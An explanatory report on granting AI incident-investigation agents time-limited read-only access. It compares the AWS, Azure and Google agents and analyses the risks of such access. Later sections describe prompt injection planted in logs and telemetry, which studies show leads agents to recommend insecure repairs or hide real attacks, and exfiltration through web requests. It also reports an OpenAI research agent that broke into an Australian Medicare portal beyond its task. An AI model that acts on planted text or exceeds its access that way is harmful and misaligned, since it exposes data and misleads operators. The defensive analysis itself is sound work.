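# Time-limited read-only access for AI agents investigating production incidents

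## What does an AI agent need to read during an incident, and what does granting access involve?

An investigation agent is an AI system that queries production data through tools to find the cause of an incident. Production is the live systems that serve a company's customers, and an incident is a failure in those systems that needs an urgent response, such as an outage or a sudden rise in errors. On-call engineers have traditionally done this work, and they often specialize in site reliability engineering (SRE), which keeps large online services running. Cloud providers and monitoring companies now sell agents that do part of this work.

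An agent needs permission to read data before it can investigate an incident. A company can leave that permission in place all the time, as it often does for its engineers, or grant it for one investigation and end it afterwards. To choose well, the company needs to know roughly what an agent reads during an incident and how computer systems check whether a request is allowed.

### An investigation, query by query

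Suppose an online shop runs as a few dozen small programs, or services. The checkout service takes the order, the payment service charges the card, and others handle stock, delivery and recommendations. At 14:02 an alert (an automatic message sent when a measurement crosses a limit) reports that the checkout service is failing. About a third of customers cannot complete their orders, and an AI agent starts investigating.

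An alert gives little more than a symptom and a time. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of guidance for reliability engineers, describes what comes next as the hypothetico-deductive method, in which the investigator observes the system, proposes a cause, tests it and repeats. An agent does the same by forming a hypothesis, sending a query that could confirm or refute it, and using the result to choose the next query.

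It helps if the agent first reads the service topology, a record of which service calls which. From this it learns that checkout depends on the payment and stock services. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a cloud root-cause agent that consults architecture documents as well as logs and metrics, and warns that reading error logs without the architecture can lead to invalid hypotheses and wasted rounds.

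The agent then turns to telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that running systems produce about themselves. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises these signals, defines a metric as a measurement captured while the software runs. The agent first suspects a rush of customers, so it checks how many checkout requests were made over the past hour and what share of them failed. The number of requests is flat, and the failures begin at 13:58. These metrics rule out a rush and show when the trouble began, but they don't explain why requests are failing.

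A trace records the path of one request through the application. The agent pulls traces for several failed orders and finds that each request passes through checkout normally, reaches the payment service, waits ten seconds and fails. The agent is now investigating the payment service, which was not named in the alert.

Logs record individual events, usually as lines of text that programmers have set their software to write. From 13:58 onwards, the payment service's log contains hundreds of copies of the same message, saying that no database connection is available. Either the database is overloaded or the payment service has too few connections to it. Another metrics query shows that the database is almost idle, which leaves the second explanation.

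The remaining evidence is outside telemetry. The payment service's configuration limits it to five database connections, and the deployment history shows that a release at 13:57 lowered the limit from fifty. By 14:09 the agent can report a cause, and an engineer can decide whether to reverse the change.

An agent may need to read more as an investigation proceeds. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which the agent read the alert, correlated metrics, analysed logs and recommended a restart. The engineer approved the restart, but it failed. The agent then noticed that the failing job was the only unhealthy one in its group of machines, which suggested that the problem was in the program or its settings rather than the infrastructure. The engineer directed it to a folder of source code that had not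 been included in the first round of reading, and in under two minutes it found the error in a recent configuration change.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on 90 staged failures in live test systems. The systems used Kubernetes, widely used software for running services across many machines. The agents issued on average between 19 and 28 read commands before first trying to change anything, and read-only Kubernetes commands made up 60 to 72 per cent of all their tool calls. The largest application had about 40 services, whereas big technology companies run thousands, so an investigation at such a company may well need more read commands.

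Telemetry alone would not have been enough in some of these tests. In one group of problems, a cap on computing resources helped keep the system degraded but produced no errors or failed traces. An agent could discover the cap only by inspecting the deployment configuration, which the agents almost never did. Agents need permission to read the configuration in such cases, but that permission is far from sufficient.

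*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes a read-only system that gathers context for each alert within about two minutes by querying monitoring data, logs, change records and dependency graphs in parallel. A person could hardly approve each query individually at that pace.

### How a system decides whether to answer

Each of those queries went to another piece of software, such as a log store or a metrics database, which had to accept or reject it. One was the agent's request for the payment service's logs between 13:55 and 14:05.

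The access decision begins with an identity, the name under which the system knows whoever is asking. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder use the still-current term "principal" for an entity that can receive authorisations, and they treat it as the unit of accountability. An agent can have its own identity or work under a person's. If it borrows an engineer's identity, the log store's records may not show which of the two read the payment logs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist on separate identities for agents partly for this reason.

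Authentication verifies the identity. A person might type a password and confirm the login on a phone. Software more often presents a secret key or a signed statement from the platform it runs on.

Once the proof succeeds, the requester needs a credential, which is a secret or token that the agent, or software acting for it, presents with each later request to prove that it may make that request. The agent's language model never needs to handle the credential, because it can write the query and the surrounding software can attach the token. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a stolen copy is as useful as the original. Many also expire at a fixed time.

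Roles and policies determine what the credential gives access to. A role is a named set of permissions that an identity can receive or take on. The shop might have one called "incident reader". The policy attached to the role defines those permissions in rules that a machine can apply. One rule might allow the holder to read logs from the payment service in production until 15:02. A grant's scope is all the actions, resources and data it covers.

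The last step is to check the request itself. The log store, or a service acting for it, identifies the identity and role behind the credential, then looks for a rule that allows this action on this resource at this moment. If there is one, the log store returns the log lines. Saltzer and Schroeder say that the system should refuse access by default, so that a resource nobody thought about stays closed. They also say that it should check every access to every object and treat any shortcut that reuses an earlier result with suspicion, because the permission may have changed since.

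Some systems issue a ticket that proves permission by itself, so they don't have to consult a list of who may read each object on every request. A ticket is quick to check, but removing someone from the list does not cancel a ticket already issued.

### Reading and writing, standing and temporary

Read-only access is permission to retrieve data or configuration but not to change it. In the checkout case, it covers everything the agent did up to 14:09 but not the repair. The test environment in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual separation between reading and changing. It has read-only tools for alerts, metrics, logs, traces, topology, cluster state and source code. Separate tools restart services, roll back releases or change settings, and those pass through an additional layer of checks.

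The distinction between reading and changing is less clear for single commands. Clark and colleagues counted some commands as reads even though they run another command inside a live service. These made up 7 to 8 per cent of the reads by one agent, OpenAI's Codex. Whether they change anything depends on the command they run. Anyone writing a read-only policy therefore has to check what each permitted action can do, because its label may be misleading. A ban on changes also does not limit what the agent can learn.

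Standing access is permission that an identity holds all the time, even when it has no task. With standing access, the agent could read the payment logs at 14:02 and also at 03:00 that morning, when nothing was wrong. Temporary access, also called just-in-time access, starts for one investigation and ends afterwards. Either kind can be read-only, and either can be broad or narrow.

Two Google publications describe agents' access to production data differently. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser with the same main title as the paper above, includes among its principles that AI systems need "continuous access to production data" to decide correctly. The longer paper, which they also co-wrote, says that agents must not operate with their developers' standing credentials and should receive access only on demand. The two statements are compatible if "continuous" means that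 agents can get the data whenever an incident begins, but they conflict if it means a permission that never expires.

### Least privilege, and why an investigation strains it

The case for narrow and short-lived access rests on the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to AI agents, which should lose any extra rights an action requires as soon as the action is complete.

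A developer can often work out in advance the smallest set of permissions that ordinary software needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app, which does a fixed range of things and can list the permissions they require. An agent has only a task in plain language, so the right permissions are unknown until somebody sets the task, and they may change when the task does. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box.

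That task specifies what the agent has to work on, whereas "Find out why checkout is failing" gives only a symptom. The cause was one setting in a different service. At 14:02 nobody could have written a policy that let the agent read only that setting and the evidence leading to it, because they would have had to know the answer already. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* similarly describes telemetry as a way for people to ask questions about novel problems, the "unknown unknowns".

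Past incidents give only modest help in guessing what an agent will need to read. Tian and colleagues take their mix of failures from a 2022 study by Ghosh and others of high-severity incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs caused 27.0 per cent of those incidents, followed by failures in dependencies (16.4), infrastructure (15.8), deployment (13.2), configuration (12.5), databases or networks (10.5) and authentication (4.6). No category comes near a majority, and the evidence for each tends to be in a different place. An agent that could read only source code and configuration would be poorly placed to investigate a large share of serious incidents.

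Letting an agent's first theory set the scope of its access is risky. In tests by Clark and colleagues, all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the fault was a missing setting on the shop's front end. One agent settled on a low memory limit elsewhere and another on the tracing system, and neither inspected the front end. If their access had been limited to fit those theories, they could not have seen the evidence against them.

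The agent's need for data still has limits. An agent investigating failed checkouts has no obvious use for payroll records, and the topology roughly limits the relevant services to those that checkout depends on, directly or indirectly. The kinds of data an agent will need are also easier to predict than the particular items. In the same tests, the agents mostly inspected three types of Kubernetes record, which cover running instances of services, their deployment settings and their stored configuration. An operator can reasonably predict that an agent will need configuration data without knowing which services it will need it for.

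The operator can start with a fairly wide scope, or start narrow and widen it as evidence comes in. Starting narrow is closer to least privilege, but it means deciding on new permissions partway through the investigation, after the agent has read a lot of text from unvetted sources.

Such text can include prompt injection, which is text an attacker places in data so that an AI system reading it will follow the attacker's instructions. In the shop's case, it could arrive in a log line that records what a customer typed into the delivery-address field.

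Filtering out planted instructions is hard because agents are supposed to act on what they find. For example, a note in the payment service's documentation to check the connection cap is also an instruction in data, but a useful one. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference lies in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and that current agents lack good ways to establish where text came from. They leave open how to extend an agent's permissions safely while untrusted text remains in its working memory. If the agent asks at 14:06 to read the payment service's configuration, the request may be based on the traces or on something a stranger typed into a form, and it can look the same either way.

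## How do current incident-investigation agents get their read access?

Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Google's Gemini Cloud Assist investigate incidents, mainly in their makers' own clouds. Each can start investigating an alert without a person present, so it needs read permission before the incident begins, and all three vendors provide standing access for this. The agents differ in whose identity they use, how a customer narrows their access, and what happens when they need more access than they have.

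### AWS DevOps Agent: standing roles for reading

A company that uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually spreads its systems over several AWS accounts, which are containers for servers, databases and other resources rather than personal logins. To use DevOps Agent, the company creates an Agent Space, which sets out which accounts the agent may investigate and which outside tools it may query. AWS treats the Agent Space as the product's main security boundary.

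The company also needs a read-only role in each of those accounts. During an investigation, DevOps Agent assumes the role and receives a credential with the role's permissions. Each credential expires within hours, but the agent has standing access. It can obtain a new credential at any time because the role and the rule that lets the agent assume it stay in place.

In July 2026, AWS tightened the rule for who can use the roles that give DevOps Agent access to a company's additional accounts. According to *What's new*, the product's change log, these roles used to trust the role in the company's primary account. They now trust the DevOps Agent service directly, under conditions that name the company's own primary account and Agent Space. Without those conditions, another AWS customer might be able to trick the shared service into using the company's roles.

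In its deployment advice, AWS suggests matching each Agent Space to an on-call team's duties. In its example, an online shop puts the production accounts for the front end, application code and databases in one Agent Space and the testing and development accounts in another. An agent with that scope could have traced the failing checkout to the payment service's connection limit. It might have missed the cause if the payment service had been in an account outside the Agent Space. AWS recommends adding the account in such cases. It warns against very broad Agent Spaces mainly because they slow the agent down and add complexity. The team chooses the accounts before any incident, and the agent can still read them afterwards.

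Customers can narrow the roles further by editing their policies. AWS gives the example of leaving out a database service that the application doesn't use. If customers keep the standard read policy, AWS decides what it contains, and AWS has widened it several times since March 2026.

AWS also applies its own limit, a session policy guardrail that its *Document history* first lists in May 2026. The guardrail caps what the agent can do even if the customer attaches a more permissive policy to the role. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, tested this by attaching a full administrator policy and asking the agent to count the events in an audit log. The query scanned about 6.25 gigabytes and then failed because the query service had to save its results in a storage location where the agent could not write. An administrator policy would normally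 allow that write, so the guardrail most likely blocked it. This is only one test, but it is another example of a reading task that requires write access.

AWS publishes some time limits on engineers' logins, but these don't affect the role through which the agent reads. A login to the agent's web app lasts up to 12 hours by default, or 10 minutes through a link from the main AWS console. The agent's optional sandbox, an isolated virtual machine in which it can write and run code, belongs to a single investigation, and AWS restricts its calls to reading. AWS describes no similar limit on the roles themselves. According to AWS, a customer who activated the agent through AWS's support site removes it by deleting the Agent Space, its two roles and any customer-owned policies that came with them.

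### One credential for one approved change

Until August 2026, DevOps Agent's own tools could open tickets and support cases but could not alter a customer's AWS resources. On 25 August, AWS introduced directed actions, operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer must enable those that create or modify resources.

To let the agent make changes, the customer registers a second role, whose standard policy is far broader than the read role's. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* allows every action on every resource outside nine services, most of which handle identities, accounts or credentials, plus eight minor actions within those nine. But the agent never works with all of these permissions at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes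 AWS's guide, which calls the role a "ceiling" and "not a standing grant".

Before making a change, the agent pauses and asks an operator to approve or reject it. According to AWS's reference page *ApprovalAction*, the operator's decision is sent back with the request's identifier, which ties it to one paused operation. After approval, AWS issues a credential with a session policy that covers only that operation and the resources it affects. The agent can build the session policy only from AWS's list of supported actions. Even with approval, the agent cannot perform some operations, including deleting resources and altering the boundaries that restrict permissions.

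Takayama tried the feature on two staged faults. In one, Takayama deleted a firewall rule to cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because adding a firewall rule was not on AWS's list of supported actions, although the role's policy allowed it. The other fault needed a new network route. The agent asked for permission, Takayama approved the request, and the agent added the route, which restored the application.

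DevOps Agent reads through a role it can use at any time, but makes each change with a credential valid for only one operation. This is partly because a repair is a named operation on a known resource, so a person can judge it and software can write a policy to fit it. An investigation involves too many queries, and they are too unpredictable, to handle this way.

That explains why AWS doesn't ask for approval before each query, but not why the reading role has no end date. AWS could give the agent a reading credential for one investigation, with a session policy that covers only the affected application. It already uses a session policy to limit what the agent can read, but as far as AWS describes it, that policy is the same for every incident. In its general security guidance for AI agents, AWS recommends that any credentials a company issues to an agent have a session policy and last 15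 to 60 minutes.

### Azure SRE Agent: its own identity, or an administrator's

When a customer creates one of Microsoft's agents, Azure gives it its own managed identity, so the customer doesn't have to store a password or key. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the customer then chooses resource groups (named collections of related resources) and one of two permission levels. The Reader level lets the agent view resources, query logs and read metrics, but it also includes one role that can change monitoring settings. The Privileged level adds roles that can change resources of the types Azure finds in the chosen groups. If the customer chooses no resource groups, the identity has no permissions.

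Microsoft mentions no end date for these roles. The agent loses access to everything in a resource group when the customer removes the group from the agent's scope. Microsoft warns that customers can't remove individual permissions, so a customer couldn't use this method to stop the agent from reading a group's logs while still letting it read the metrics.

If the managed identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use a person's instead, which is called on-behalf-of access. When a command fails with an authorisation error, the agent shows the user a request to run it again with that user's credentials, stating the scope involved. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve the request, and only from a work or school account.

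Azure encrypts the resulting token and stores it in the approval record. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the token for every operation in that task, but not in other tasks or sessions. When the task is complete, the agent goes back to using its managed identity.

*Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, another version of the same Microsoft documentation, omits the reuse. It says that the borrowed permissions "are not retained" and that the agent returns to its own identity after the operation. An administrator relying on this version could reasonably think that one click covers one command, when in a deep investigation it may cover many. Neither version gives the token's lifetime or explains when Microsoft deletes the stored copy.

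On-behalf-of access is probably the closest any of the three products comes to granting access for a single investigation. Microsoft's examples all involve changes, such as restarting a service, but Microsoft applies the same permission check to everything the agent does. In principle, a customer could leave a sensitive resource group out of the agent's scope and have an administrator lend access when an incident requires it. An administrator would then have to be available at any hour, and the token might well allow much more than reading the group's logs.

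### Gemini Cloud Assist: the person's identity, or a separate one

When an engineer asks Gemini Cloud Assist a question in chat, the assistant uses the engineer's own permissions and cannot see any resource that the engineer can't. This is Google's normal approach for chat, and it is similar to Microsoft's exception. Google Cloud requires the engineer's explicit consent before the assistant changes anything.

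If a company already restricts its engineers' access carefully, the same restrictions apply to the assistant without any new grants. But an engineer with broad standing access passes all of it to the assistant, including access unrelated to the incident. Google Cloud's audit logs also record the assistant's actions under the engineer's identity, an arrangement that Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google reject.

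Background work needs a different arrangement because no engineer has signed in. When Gemini Cloud Assist investigates an alert by itself, it uses an agent identity that Google Cloud creates for one project (a container of resources). An administrator must explicitly grant roles to this identity. By default it can read only telemetry, and it needs further authorisation to open sensitive data in databases or storage. That default is close to least privilege, but it might not have been enough to explain the failing checkout, because the decisive evidence was in the payment service's configuration.

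An agent's default access also depends on which roles an administrator adds. Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist* lists suggested starting roles for both people and agent identities. For deploying, updating and troubleshooting databases, it lists a database administrator role as well as roles for viewing logs and metrics. Judging by its name, the database administrator role allows much more than reading, and an agent that only investigates is unlikely to need it.

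Google Cloud's guidance on the two identities doesn't specify how long the access lasts or how to remove it. Both identities get their access through ordinary role grants, so an administrator can presumably end it by revoking the roles.

The table compares the three products. AWS and Azure each have one row for everyday read access and one for the exceptional grant, and Google has one row for each identity.

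| Access | Whose identity | How long it lasts | How it is narrowed | How it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent, reading | The agent's, through a role in each AWS account | No end date | Accounts in the Agent Space, policies on the roles, AWS's guardrail | Customer deletes the Agent Space and its roles |
| AWS DevOps Agent, directed changes | The agent's, through a second role | One approved operation | Operator's approval, AWS's list of supported actions, session policy | Credential covers no other operation; customer can turn the feature off |
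| Azure SRE Agent, normal operation | The agent's managed identity | No end date | Resource groups and the choice of Reader or Privileged | Customer removes the whole resource group |
| Azure SRE Agent, on-behalf-of access | An administrator's | One operation, or one deep-investigation task | Administrator decides on each request | Agent returns to its managed identity |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, chat | The person asking | As long as the person has the permissions | The person's own roles | Presumably, administrator withdraws the person's roles |
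| Gemini Cloud Assist, background work | A separate agent identity for the project | No end date given | Telemetry only by default, then roles an administrator adds | Presumably, administrator withdraws the agent's roles |

### Connections to outside monitoring tools

Many companies keep their telemetry with a separate monitoring provider, such as Datadog, Dynatrace, New Relic or Splunk. An AWS role doesn't give the agent access to that telemetry, so it needs another credential that the provider accepts.

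DevOps Agent connects to these tools in two steps. An administrator first registers each tool once for the whole AWS account, and every Agent Space in the account can use that registration. Each Agent Space then connects to particular parts of the tool, such as certain Splunk data sources or GitHub repositories.

The credential varies by tool. Dynatrace and GitHub use OAuth, a standard in which the administrator approves the connection with Dynatrace or GitHub, which then issues a token to AWS, so AWS never handles the administrator's password. New Relic uses an API key, a long secret that identifies the customer's software. Splunk uses a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Datadog supports OAuth and, since October 2026, has also let customers use keys or access tokens.

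AWS describes this process inconsistently. In its deployment advice, it tells customers they can attach Datadog, New Relic and Splunk directly to an Agent Space without registering them for the account, but in its security documentation, it lists all three among the tools that use account-level registration. The change log fits the security documentation better, because in an August 2026 entry, AWS describes registering several Splunk deployments in one AWS account.

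These connections exist before an incident and continue after it. Every 90 days, Datadog's OAuth connection requires a new refresh token, the secret that software uses to obtain further access tokens. Replacing a secret limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but it doesn't end the agent's access. Since August 2026, customers have been able to replace a tool's credential without disconnecting any Agent Space, which makes replacement easier and keeps the access continuous.

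The customer has to restrict access in the outside tool as well as in AWS. AWS recommends read-only permissions for every connected source, but the monitoring company enforces them. If a customer supplies an API key that can also delete dashboards, narrowing the AWS role doesn't remove that permission.

For tools without a built-in connection, customers can add a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI systems. An Agent Space can have up to 500 MCP tools, and AWS advises customers to expose only read-only tools and enable only those relevant to investigations. Some MCP servers accept requests that the agent signs with its AWS role, so the customer doesn't need a separate long-lived secret and can control the connection through the same role the agent uses for its other reads. Azure SRE Agent also has connectors, which can use its managed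 identity.

Deleting an Agent Space may leave its connection to an outside tool in place. AWS's summary of the removal procedure lists the Agent Space, the roles and the policies, but not registered tools, which other Agent Spaces may still be using. To end the agent's access to Datadog, a customer would be wise to deregister Datadog in AWS and revoke the token in Datadog.

### Does Kubernetes access end with the investigation?

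AWS does describe one kind of read access as temporary. Many of its customers run Kubernetes through EKS, a managed service in which a cluster is a group of machines under common control. Permission to read an AWS account doesn't automatically let an identity read what's inside a cluster. One way to allow that is an access entry, a record that links an AWS identity to permissions within the cluster.

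An AWS article says that when a customer uses DevOps Agent through AWS's support site, the site takes the cluster's name from the customer's description of the problem and automatically creates an access entry. According to AWS, the entry gives read-only permissions "for the duration of the investigation", and AWS will automatically revoke the agent's credentials when the investigation ends.

The rest of AWS's documentation suggests the entry itself stays. The same article's instructions for removing the agent include deleting the access entry from the cluster. *Option 2*, AWS's guide to the minimum permissions for the support site, lists permissions to look up access entries, create them and attach policies to them, but not to delete them. The agent's own role is read-only, so it presumably can't delete the entry either. AWS elsewhere calls the entry "revocable", which means somebody can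 remove it but not that it will disappear by itself.

Customers could easily overlook the access entry. AWS lists the resources it creates when a customer activates the agent from the support site. That list includes the Agent Space and the roles but not the access entry, and AWS's summary of its removal procedure also omits the entry.

AWS's claims are compatible if it revokes the agent's credential but leaves the cluster's access entry in place. The support site reuses the same role for later investigations, so the cluster would still accept the agent if it returned with a new credential for that role. A customer can check this inference from the documentation by listing the cluster's access entries after an investigation closes.

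A company that wants the agent's access to expire can put an access broker between the agent and the cluster. Apono, which sells such a broker, gives instructions for granting AI agents access to EKS for five minutes at a time. The agent can request access only on behalf of its associated user, and the broker approves the request automatically if that user meets the company's conditions. The agent can't extend the grant and has to ask again when it expires. The investigation of the failing checkout took seven minutes, so it would have needed two grants. Apono's broker doesn't investigate incidents itself. Because approval is automatic, nobody considers whether a particular request makes sense, but the agent would have to make a new request to read the cluster at 03:00 the next morning.

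## What harm can an agent do with read-only access?

An agent with read-only access can expose private data, repeat false information that outsiders have planted, or slow a struggling system with its queries. Its read-only role may also turn out to allow some changes. These risks are the only reason to make an agent ask for access again every five minutes, which will slow down some investigations. A time limit helps with some of these risks far more than with others.

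### Passwords and personal data in logs

Programmers write log messages to help with debugging, so the messages often include the data the software was handling when it failed. As Shah notes in *LogJack* (2026), a study of AI agents that debug cloud systems, an error message typically includes the user input that caused the error. If a customer types a password into the username box by mistake, the record of the failed login may contain the password. A programmer who logs whole web requests to find a bug can also capture the authentication tokens in them. Names, addresses and order details get into logs in the same way.

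A password in a log can let someone get around the read-only limit, because the limit applies only to the agent's own credential. If the payment service's log contained a database password and the agent's report included it, anyone who saw the report might be able to log in and change the database, even though the agent had no permission to do so.

According to AWS, DevOps Agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries, and customers should redact it before it reaches their logs. This protects it from every later reader, including people. But programmers can only redact the data they expect, which is unlikely to include a password typed into the username box. To protect the data they miss, the company has to limit which logs the agent can read.

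The agent may also have access to places where companies deliberately store secrets. Takayama lists the permissions that customers could add to DevOps Agent's reading role at the end of July 2026. They cover stored files, database items, correspondence with AWS support, and application settings, which in many companies include passwords. Another permission lets the agent decrypt data, so encryption would not protect that data from it. Customers have to add these permissions themselves, but the list grew from five services to eight in about five weeks.

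### The flaw in Azure SRE Agent

Data can also leak through a flaw in the product that runs the agent. In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed such a flaw in Azure SRE Agent, listed as CVE-2026-32173 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. According to the catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the product did not properly verify who was connecting, so an attacker could obtain information over the network without any existing privileges or help from a legitimate user.

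The flaw affected the SignalR hub in the agent's gateway. SignalR is Microsoft's software for sending live updates from a server to connected users. The entry doesn't specify what an outsider could see, but the hub's function suggests that it was live traffic between the agent and its users, which could include the agent's findings and extracts from logs. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity, with the highest rating for loss of confidentiality and no effect on data integrity or service availability.

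Microsoft lists an official fix, and the entry marks the product as hosted only by its vendor, so customers presumably had nothing to install. On 3 April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate an attack. Customers would have struggled to notice an attack themselves, because eavesdropping doesn't break anything.

Narrowing the agent's role would not have fixed the vulnerability, since the outsider didn't need that role, but it would have reduced what the outsider could overhear. An agent that reads from many systems gathers in one place information that an attacker would otherwise need several break-ins to collect.

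A second flaw in the same product followed in August. Spanish national cybersecurity institute INCIBE's entry *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check that let someone with legitimate access gain higher privileges. The flaw's severity score is 9.9.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can also disclose data when no attacker is involved, by trying too hard to answer a question. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was doing research, not investigating an incident, and nobody had given it access to the files it read.

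According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, so it did slightly more than read.

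Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The known loss was therefore modest, but internal program files and settings can help a later attacker.

The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. The team notified the agency responsible on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. In November, he announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

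This agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a commercial investigation agent may well be less likely to do the same. But an investigation agent also has a question to answer, and it starts inside the company's systems with a working credential. Its instructions specify what to find out but don't prevent it from looking elsewhere, so the systems it can reach have to limit what it can read.

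### False evidence in telemetry

An attacker can put text in front of an investigation agent without having access to the logs it reads. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever sends a request to a cloud service chooses some of the text in the resulting log entry, such as the request's parameters and the User-Agent header. A provider that keeps accurate logs has to record this text as it arrives.

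Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* as the first security analysis of agents for IT operations. They tested two agents, each running on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, that managed three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. Acting as outsiders without inside knowledge, the researchers sent faulty requests that caused errors and placed the researchers' text in the telemetry. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair that would weaken security, such as returning to an old program version with known flaws. More than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert, which started the agent.

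Pasquini and colleagues tested each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and harmful repair five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of trials. Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4.1 (84 per cent) than on the older GPT-4o (96 per cent). They succeeded least often on the hotel site (82 per cent), because outsiders could only insert text into the web addresses recorded in its traces, where the encoding garbled it.

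Ten standard versions of prompt injection all failed, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. The text that worked offered an answer to the question the agent was already investigating instead of trying to replace its task. That makes it much harder to tell from a useful note in a log.

These agents could run commands, but the researchers counted an attack as successful even if the agent only proposed the harmful repair. The result matters for read-only agents too, because an engineer may carry out the proposal. The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. The researchers didn't test whether engineers would accept the advice.

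The 90 per cent figure may overstate the danger in a real outage. The applications had no faults, so the only real cause the agents could find was the flood of bad requests. In the checkout case, an agent would have had to weigh the planted explanation against a real change to the connection limit. The models also date from August 2024 and April 2025.

Two studies from 2026 help to separate the harm that needs write access from the harm that doesn't. Shah placed 32 harmful texts in realistic cloud logs and error reports and tested eight models on each text five times. The test software intercepted any commands the models issued. When the prompt invited the models to fix problems, the share of trials in which they issued the planted command ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told them only to investigate and report, seven models issued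 it in less than 2 per cent of trials, but Llama still issued it in 30 per cent.

Llama's result is a good reason to set the read-only limit in the agent's permissions as well as its prompt. Shah argues that an agent with only reading tools cannot run an attacker's code or raise its own privileges, whatever it reads. That seems right for the agent's own actions, but it doesn't cover the advice the agent gives. Recognising an attack wasn't enough to make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued some other risky command in 19 per cent.

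*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested a model with no tools. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a security analyst, read synthetic log entries and produced a label, a summary or a recommendation. It could do harm only by misleading whoever read its output. Without defences, text planted in the logs succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases on average, and the strongest defence reduced this to 11.8 per cent.

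Those averages include two types of planted text that rarely or never worked. The most effective type imitated the log's structure. Without defences, it made the model's summary omit or play down a real attack in 96 per cent of cases. Filtering out suspicious words reduced that to 27 per cent, and forcing the model to choose among prewritten conclusions reduced it to 38 per cent. The model almost never labelled the attack harmless outright, so a check for that label would have missed nearly all of the failures. An investigation agent also mainly produces summaries, but the study used one small model and looked at attacks rather than outages, so its exact rates may not carry over.

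### Defences against planted text

Software that scans text for prompt injection has performed badly on logs. Microsoft's detector caught one of Shah's 32 texts, Google's caught none and an open-source detector caught one, although they detected the same texts outside a log. Pasquini and colleagues' texts also got past three detectors. AWS relies partly on such detectors to protect DevOps Agent, but neither study tested that product.

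Removing outsiders' words before the agent reads them worked better. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool, AIOpsShield, that does this. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends requests containing a unique marker word to the application, then searches the telemetry for that word. Outsiders can write to any place where the marker appears. For each of these entries, the tool makes a template showing which part is untrusted. During an investigation, it replaces that part with a neutral label, such as a numbered user. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused fifty errors.

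AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their trials, and they found no practical loss in the agents' ability to solve incidents. It would probably also hide some personal data. But it covers only the entries that its setup phase found, and it doesn't protect against text planted in other sources, such as a malicious tool. It could also hide the cause of an incident when that cause is something a customer typed, such as an unusual character in an address that crashes the checkout. An engineer could still find that character in the original log.

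AWS also asks customers to ensure that the data sources they connect contain trusted data. A public online shop can hardly ensure this for its logs, because they include text from shoppers.

### How stolen data gets out

An attacker who tricks an agent into reading a password must also get the agent to send it somewhere the attacker can look, such as a support ticket, a chat message or a website. A web request can carry the password in its address, so an attacker who runs the website can find it in the site's request log. This route is easy to overlook because fetching a web page looks like reading.

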